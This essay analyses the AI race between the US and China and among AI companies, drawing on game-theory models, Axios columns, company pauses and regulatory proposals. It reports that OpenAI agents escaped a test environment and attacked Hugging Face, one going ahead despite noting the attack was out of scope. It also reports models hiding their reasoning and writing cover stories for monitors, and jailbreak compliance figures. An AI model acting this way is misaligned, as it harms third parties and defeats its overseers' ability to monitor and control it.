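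If a disaster counts as a 20-point loss, racing against a careful rival stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds 5%. Someone who puts p(doom) at 1% can therefore reasonably favor racing, while someone who puts it at 20% does not. But the relevant number is how much danger racing adds, and Musk and Amodei estimated the total danger.

A checkable agreement can help even without any danger. Suppose both countries promise to be careful, and inspectors have a probability *q* of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to start racing too. A cheating country then gets 4 − 2*q* points on average, which is less than the 3 points for keeping the promise whenever *q* is above one half, so inspection doesn't have to be perfect. But Sullivan's point that algorithms are harder to count than missiles is a good reason to worry that *q* would be low.

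In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a richer model in which teams choose how careful to be. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The "enmity" *e* measures how much a team hates losing, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

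When teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, a small cut ε in safety raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing to a rival. The cut also adds a disaster risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the risk balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). If that value is above 1, teams choose full safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, each team picks a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it rises to 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, it falls to zero.

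So the fear of losing is dangerous in its own right. People who expect enslavement to Chinese AI are close to full enmity (*e* = 1) and will accept a great deal of risk to avoid losing. If both teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster in the full-enmity example rises from 50% to 67%. The leader then sets its safety at Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up, so a leader with a close rival takes more risks. In the model, the first AI decides everything, an assumption that many critics of the race reject.

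### Whether there is a race

On June 2 VandeHei and Allen wrote that "virtually every person studying the geopolitical chessboard" shared Trump's and Biden's view of the stakes. That fairly describes leading politicians. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's top Democrat, has warned that falling behind China on AI would mean falling behind everywhere. Some analysts agree, and the R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* warns of a "techno-authoritarian future". But it was easy to find someone who disagreed.

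In July 2025 their colleague Scott Rosenberg called the race "a convenient fiction that marshals money and minds" in Axios' *AI's global race in the dark*. He argued that nobody had said what the prize was or could say with confidence which of two models was smarter. He expected any lead to mean little because innovations spread quickly. That September, speakers at an Axios event agreed that America must win but disagreed about what winning meant. White House adviser Sriram Krishnan measured it by market share, which favors selling chips to China. Amodei called selling those chips "mortgaging our future". Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* concluded that people could use the race to argue for almost any position.

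In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Kyle Chan said the idea of a race oversimplifies the relationship between the two countries. David Edelman, a former Obama adviser, agreed, but thought the race was more of an after-the-fact justification for policy in America and more of a real driving force in China. His view is nearly the reverse of the usual criticism, which treats the race as an American invention.

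Arbel and Tokson argue that racing can speed up the rival. OpenAI showed with o1 in September 2024 that reasoning models worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. If rivals can catch up this fast, the numbers in the table change. Suppose a careful country could get 2.5 points instead of 1 by copying, while the country that raced got less than 3. Both would then choose caution even if there were no danger. Arbel and Tokson admit that some technologies, such as stealth aircraft, have kept their lead for decades, and that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages. They answer that using superintelligence before anyone can make it safe would be "collective suicide with extra steps". This is a strong reason not to use it, but it doesn't settle what America should do if China goes ahead.

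Transformer describes how companies have used the race with China to argue against regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind China. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI action plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including to ask for looser copyright rules on training data. This weakens the claim that Washington's reluctance to regulate "can all be traced to China", since companies had their own reasons to oppose rules and found China a useful argument.

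Talk of a race may also affect China. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer about a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, just as Trump's plan came out. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for guardrails. This is only one anecdote, but it illustrates how a race could become real because each side believes in it.

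### Whether a lead buys safety

Some people want America further ahead because they worry about AI safety. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that when Chinese labs are close behind, companies feel more pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic wants tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs). It thinks these could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would also improve the prospects for safety talks with China. It agrees with the critics that "race" can wrongly suggest a finish line.

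The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this argument some support, because a leader with a larger lead (Δ) takes fewer risks. Anthropic also has evidence that it matters who leads. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8%. Anthropic can also answer Arbel and Tokson on leaks, because it regards smuggled chips and distillation as loopholes that Washington can close.

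But Anthropic competes with the labs it wants to hold back, and a lead of 12 to 24 months is several times the lead most testers measured in 2026. A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to be more careful. Anthropic shows why a close Chinese rival would make that harder, but it doesn't show that American companies would slow down without one, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be competing with each other.

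## The race among the AI companies and the calls to slow it

VandeHei and Allen had been covering that domestic competition since January 2025. The day after the Sullivan column, they reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Coming soon* that AI insiders expected a top company, "possibly OpenAI", to announce a breakthrough within weeks that would unleash "Ph.D.-level super-agents". An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps with little human direction. A super-agent, as VandeHei and Allen imagined it, could design, test and deliver new payment software from a single request. They added that Altman had scheduled a closed-door briefing for US officials on January 30, and that several OpenAI staff were telling friends they felt "jazzed and spooked". They also quoted Mark Zuckerberg, who thought Meta and its competitors would probably have an AI in 2025 that could work as a midlevel engineer.

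### The hype dispute

After the column appeared, Altman complained on X that hype was "out of control again". He wrote that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the following month, and that people should cut their expectations "100x". Two days after the column, Meyer (2025), in *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, called it "rather breathless" and found "more than a whiff of hype" in the whole affair.

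Altman was denying a rumor about AGI that had grown out of a writer's online post and teasers from OpenAI's own employees, as Nolan reported in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl* (2025). He wasn't answering Axios directly, and VandeHei and Allen had not claimed that OpenAI had AGI. Altman himself had encouraged the excitement. Meyer recalled his tweet from less than three weeks earlier: "Near the singularity; unclear which side."

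VandeHei and Allen warned readers that the AI world is "full of hype" and that investors gain from it. They quoted Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, complaining about vague hype on social media. But they set the warning aside because "sources say this coming advancement is significant", and those unnamed sources included people at the leading AI companies. The column did not mention Axios's deal with OpenAI, which Axios had announced four days earlier.

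OpenAI released an agent called Operator on January 23. It could carry out tasks in a web browser but was far from able to build payment software unaided. The forecast looks much more accurate with a later deadline. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code inside the company. By July VandeHei and Allen were describing engineers who gave models millions of lines of code and walked away for days. Being a year or so early is a large error in a report about what a company will announce in the coming weeks, though it would be a small one in a forecast about technology.

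### From the Manhattan Project to a standoff

In October 2025 VandeHei and Allen wrote in Axios that American companies were treating the AI race "like a modern Manhattan Project" and spending enormous sums to reach superintelligence before China. They focused mainly on inequality, arguing that AI was enriching its builders and investors while Washington did nothing to prepare workers for the shock.

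The comparison to the Manhattan Project fits the scale of the spending but leaves out the competition among the companies. The Manhattan Project was a single government program, and the government could have slowed it with an order. In 2025 several companies were spending their investors' money to beat one another as well as China, and none of them could slow the others.

"We've been warned", published in Axios on April 29, 2026, shows how much the AI companies stood to gain. Anthropic's annualized revenue, its current rate of sales projected over a year, rose from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $9 billion a year later and $30 billion in April 2026. More than 1,000 companies were each spending over $1 million a year on Claude, twice as many as two months earlier.

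The companies were also disclosing less about their models. VandeHei and Allen cited a Stanford transparency index that had fallen from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. Competition is a plausible cause, since publishing a method also helps rivals, but they offered no evidence that it was.

Another of their six "facts" is that Anthropic, despite the race, decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the general public because the model was so good at hacking. It gave just over 40 organizations access so that defenders could prepare. "No regulator forced Anthropic to adopt this strategy," VandeHei and Allen wrote, adding that others might not do the same.

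In "Three big AI trends collide" (Axios, July 9), VandeHei and Allen argued that autonomous agents were turning the AI race "from a commercial sprint into a national-security standoff". In June, the US government had already restricted Anthropic's newer Fable and Mythos models for nearly three weeks over security concerns, using export controls and letters from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. An unnamed US official said the controls had been effective in getting Anthropic to work with the administration. OpenAI delayed its Sol model after consulting the government, and VandeHei and Allen put "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the delay.

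American officials were considering a new body to vet models, perhaps with other nations, and discussing how to keep American models from China. VandeHei and Allen described these discussions as "very preliminary". Reuters reported that Beijing was also considering limits on foreign access to Chinese models.

The companies were also still racing each other. The day before the column appeared, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, released Grok 4.5, a model three times the size of its predecessor. Musk promised another, nearly twice as large, for the following month. VandeHei and Allen closed their column by describing "a neck-and-neck race for frontier supremacy". They portray Anthropic and OpenAI as the leaders and Musk as making a comeback, and give Google and Meta much less attention.

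### "Then why are you racing to build it?"

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, but went ahead because other agents were doing it.

On September 4 VandeHei and Allen wrote in Axios that the companies were racing toward superintelligence "with no required oversight". No federal agency had to approve a model, and companies mostly decided for themselves when to report worrying behavior. But the June restrictions, which VandeHei and Allen had covered, showed that the government could hold a model back. The two wrote that the companies had their "foot on the gas", although they reported in the same column that OpenAI had slowed its most advanced training to strengthen security after the break-in.

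Six days later they wrote in Axios that the AI industry was struggling to explain itself. If a company tells Americans that tomorrow's AI could be vastly more powerful, they wrote, the obvious response is "Then why are you racing to build it?" That week Jacob Coxon had quit Anthropic after four months and warned that AI could end humanity. His warning drew 142 million views on X. Senator Chris Murphy accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first".

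Amodei answered the question in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay he published at the end of November 2026. He thinks a careful company can make its rivals more careful, because they copy its published safety methods and its reputation attracts researchers they also want. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He admits that it works better for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

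His account comes from his own recruiting experience, but it has some outside support. In October Maria Curi reported in *AI's rebellion phase* (2026), a newsletter by Fried and Mills, that a small group of elite researchers had extraordinary influence inside OpenAI and other labs, and that any deal to slow down would have to satisfy them too. So although speed can help a company compete for customers, some caution helps it compete for staff. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

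### Whether a company can slow down alone

Many people inside the labs think that no company can safely slow down alone. On July 28, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, gave the first count of signers, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* later put it above 1,200. The signers asked Washington to create international tools for deliberately slowing development if AI begins to advance beyond human control, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the petition, and he wanted governments rather than any one company to control the tools.

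In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further, writing that no lab had solved alignment (making a model stick to its intended goals) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. On September 12 Amodei published his first essay on pacing AI. Within nine hours Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed its direction, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

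VandeHei and Allen wrote in Axios on November 24 that most leading AI companies would "gladly slow down a bit" and accept enforceable government oversight "if their rivals did", but that someone needs to force them.

If that is true, the companies are like the two countries facing a shared danger in the earlier table, and they would follow a rule they all trusted with almost no enforcement. But a company that planned to race ahead while its rivals slowed down would say the same thing, so what the companies did when no rule restrained their rivals is better evidence than what they say.

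| Step in 2026 | What prompted it | Choice or order | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos Preview, April | The model's hacking ability | Choice | No general release; just over 40 organizations still got access |
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos restricted, June | Government security concerns | Order | Nearly three weeks |
| OpenAI delays Sol, before July 9 | Government consultations | Unclear | Not stated |
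| OpenAI slows its most advanced training, summer | Hugging Face break-in | Choice, after a public scandal | Not stated |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Results of its own alignment tests | Choice | One planned release |
| Anthropic delays its next training run, November | A higher safety standard, according to Amodei | Choice | At least six weeks |

The June restrictions show only that governments can impose caution. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview voluntarily, but it probably gave up little by doing so. A public release could have given criminals a weapon and led the government to act against the company, whose sales were growing extremely fast without it. OpenAI slowed its training only after its agents had attacked another company.

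GPT-6.1 Astra is a stronger case. Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it gave up much less than it would have by shelving a whole generation.

Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence against the claim that competition keeps AI companies from being cautious. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by six weeks for its next model, mainly to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. He says no incident prompted the delay. He considers six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than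 a few months apart.

Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months, so six weeks is between about an eighth and a quarter of it. Six weeks is nearly half of the lead if it is 93 days, as Raschka counted in December. The actual loss may be smaller, because a late start to training doesn't have to delay the finished model by as much. Even so, Anthropic gave up time that its rivals could use.

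Competition therefore seems to limit companies' caution without eliminating it. Companies have slowed down on their own, but the delays with a known length lasted weeks, and none has promised to stand still while the others overtake it. Amodei similarly wrote in his September essay that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks that leaves far too little time. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, so America probably needs an agreement with China.

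### Whether to believe the companies

VandeHei and Allen wrote on November 24 that readers should "just believe" executives who warn that AI is slipping out of control. As evidence, they cited the executives' own statements, about two dozen researchers inside the companies who considered their AI too powerful to release, and "near-daily glitches at airports or banks".

The glitches don't support the point, because they are evidence of rushed repairs rather than of AI that its makers can't control. Two days earlier, VandeHei and Allen (2026) had written in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* that most of the recent glitches seemed to come from companies and government agencies trying to secure their systems against future attacks.

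The researchers' accounts are better evidence. In the newsletter that carried the November 24 column, Madison Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their unreleased models could be released safely. Her story was the lead item in Allen's *AI employees sound alarm* (2026). Some of her sources said that the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources, but some were outside the companies, and some insiders thought the problems could be fixed.

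On December 2, VandeHei and Allen (2026) returned to the subject in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, under the headline "AI leaders beg: Stop us, please!" They wrote that the most powerful AI companies were begging "to be slowed down or stopped". But Amodei, their main example, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in the essay they cite. He wants mandatory risk assessments, audits, outside evaluators working inside the labs, and government power to block a training run or release. He also wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one.

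The other leaders in the column asked for different things. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass humans. Hassabis endorsed a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, which commits Google to much less. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft said there was "no path forward without regulation". VandeHei and Allen quoted nobody from Meta or SpaceXAI. In July, Zuckerberg had argued that spreading powerful AI widely was the safeguard against a few companies and governments controlling the future.

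David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that big companies can afford and small ones can't. Hallas's *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (2026) reports that Sacks had suggested in September that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated". Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) responded to the December column by similarly suggesting that the companies might just want to block new competitors.

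VandeHei and Allen argued that the pleas should be believed because businesses have fought limits on competition "since the dawn of capitalism". But established companies sometimes welcome rules that keep others out. VandeHei and Allen answered Sacks that small models can be dangerous too, which is true but doesn't address his point about cost.

A better answer to Sacks is that, although audits and resident evaluators do favor companies with money, a wait between one model and the next would mostly slow the companies at the front. In September, Sacks also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, writing that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". By that test, Anthropic's six-week delay counts in its favor.

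Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, made nearly the opposite accusation, that tech companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the reverse. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. Sacks thinks the companies want regulation too much and Bores thinks they don't really want it, but both could be right about a company that wants only rules it helped to write. OpenAI's record in the states is a good reason to judge it by the bills it supports.

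### Congress and the Trump-Xi talks

On September 29 the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen reported "no new laws, no real enforcement". That was accurate, although members of Congress had been working on legislation. In early December Transformer described three major proposals to regulate frontier AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

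Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei wants, because it would place government evaluators inside the companies and allow limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and at the current pace the companies would release several more models before then.

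The administration's main objection was still China. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause." Later that month he worked with Chinese officials on a hotline before Trump met Xi. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments had agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November, and to open a channel for serious incidents. (Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence," so the title doesn't mean that the talks cover only systems smarter than humans.) On November 11, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

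This is more than the Biden administration's single meeting in Geneva achieved, but it doesn't contradict VandeHei's claim that there is "zero chance" of a pause, because neither government agreed to slow AI development. The White House didn't explain which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.
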